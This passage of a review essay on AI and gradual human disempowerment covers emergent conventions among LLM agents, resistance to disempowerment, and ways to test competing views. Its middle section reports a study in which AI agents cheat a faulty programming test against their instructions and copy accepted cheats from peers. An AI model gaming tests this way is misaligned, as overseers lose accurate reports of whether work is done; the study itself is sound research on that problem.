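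Zhong and colleagues say their model lacks strong support from data. It assumes that everyone uses the same AI system and that its effects never change. They also accept that AI might let people go through rounds of learning much faster, which could make up for the loss of variety. The model measures skill, not welfare, so a group could do well in it by getting better at making addictive games. The model gives a reason to keep many different AI models in use, but it doesn't show that competition between groups would protect people's interests.

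### Dissent and the speed of change

AI agents can form their own norms, and some of these are much easier for a minority to overturn than others. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had AI agents play a naming game similar to the one in which a quarter of the players could change a human group's convention. Two agents each picked a letter, and they gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Groups of 24 soon settled on one letter.

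The researchers then added agents that always picked a different letter. With one AI model, a single such agent in a group of 48 (2 per cent) was sometimes enough to change the whole group's choice, while with another it could take 67 per cent. Agents that had no preference between two letters when tested alone also tended to settle on a particular one as a group, so testing agents individually may not reveal which norms they will adopt together. But the letters had no meaning, no people took part, and the AI models are now old.

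Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a more important norm. In 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, he set programming problems with a faulty test that agents could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Four per cent of agents cheated when they had seen only honest work by their teammates, compared with 94 per cent when they had seen a cheat that the system had accepted. An AI reviewer that rejected all but one of 172 cheats did not stop cheating from spreading, since 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats still cheated.

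Warnings worked much better, especially early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 after two warnings. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent cheated despite a warning.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rules. In a separate experiment, however, 70 per cent of agents who had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not. One AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks,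 so it isn't clear how often cheating spreads this way in ordinary work.

If AI agents come to do much of a society's work, bad practices could spread among them before anyone notices. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar worry about people. It took years for the public to become wary of spam and addictive social media, and AI could produce and test persuasive messages much faster than that. AI could also help people find and correct harms sooner, but the rejected cheats show that detecting a problem does not always stop it.

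AI could help human dissenters to translate their arguments, organise meetings and find out how many people agree with them, which made a big difference in the experiment with blue and green. It could also help governments to identify dissenters, or flood a debate with fake supporters so that people can't tell what their neighbours think. Voters can still push back. Reuters reports that a backlash against the rapid build-out of AI helped decide the American midterm elections of 2026.

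### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out this kind of resistance. In his view, they treat technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers. They describe many ways one loss of influence leads to another, but hardly any in which people notice the loss and reverse it.

He points to the Luddites and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may organise better than the Luddites did. People also tend to resist when they feel they are losing a freedom. He thinks the European Union's welfare states may cope better with job losses than the United States. He expects that fear of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, and that this "social singularity"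 could redirect or even stop its development.

Jedlička is probably right that people would not give up their influence quietly. But resistance can fail, as it did for the Luddites, and it depends partly on leverage that AI could remove. Striking writers, for example, have power because studios need them to write scripts. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, while employers and governments still need people. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but expect AI-equipped security forces to make it much harder. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power, and that disempowerment could continue for a long time before people rebel.

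People can also individually refuse AI products, and nobody has to confide in a chatbot. That choice protects them less once their employers and friends expect them to use AI. As with early farming, each person may have a good reason to adopt AI even if everyone would be better off without it.

Institutions may also outlast the conditions that produced them. The ban on slavery survived the decline of British power, and Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. These examples are encouraging, but Norway's government still needed people to work and serve in the army. No country has ever stopped needing its citizens' labour, so there is no precedent to show whether their rights would survive.

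### Which observations would tell the views apart

The choice view predicts that people will give up harmful AI products once they can see the harm, and will use whatever influence they have to keep the laws that protect them. The dependence view predicts that groups AI replaces will start to lose protection even if they are well informed. On Buchanan and Powell's theory, the outcome depends mostly on whether AI makes people feel secure or afraid. Hanson would expect shared values to keep changing without much correction, and to change in the same direction wherever people rely on the same few AI systems.

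| Situation | Choice view | Dependence view | Buchanan and Powell |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the work, but people have secure incomes and a free vote | Voters keep their protections | Protections erode | Concern for outsiders widens |
| Employers still need people, but AI makes life feel dangerous | Voters keep their protections | Protections mostly hold | Concern for outsiders narrows |
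| Rich, safe countries no longer need foreign workers | Foreigners gain little | Foreigners lose ground | Foreigners gain |

The first situation is the most informative, because people would have lost their leverage but not their vote or their safety. Countries will probably adopt AI at different speeds, so researchers could compare those that reach this situation early with those that reach it late. They would need to allow for earlier trends, since democracy was already declining in many countries before AI could replace many workers. They would also have to wait, because rights written into law can take decades to erode.

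Testing the choice view requires knowing whether people are still choosing. Sahoo proposes an index of human influence over culture. It would track how much popular work people make themselves, how far people rather than AI systems decide what others see, how much people talk with one another rather than with AI, and how varied AI's output is. The index could fall while people's lives improved, since a song written by a machine can still comfort someone, so it would be most useful alongside measures of health, freedom and security. If human influence fell sharply for decades while those measures kept improving for everyone, including people without leverage, that would be strong evidence against the dependence view.

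Users' approval is a poor test, because AI may change what they want. A better test would be to pay randomly chosen users of AI companions to stop for six months, then compare their health and friendships with those of users who carried on. It would count against the choice view if the people who stopped did much better but most of them later went back to using the companions.
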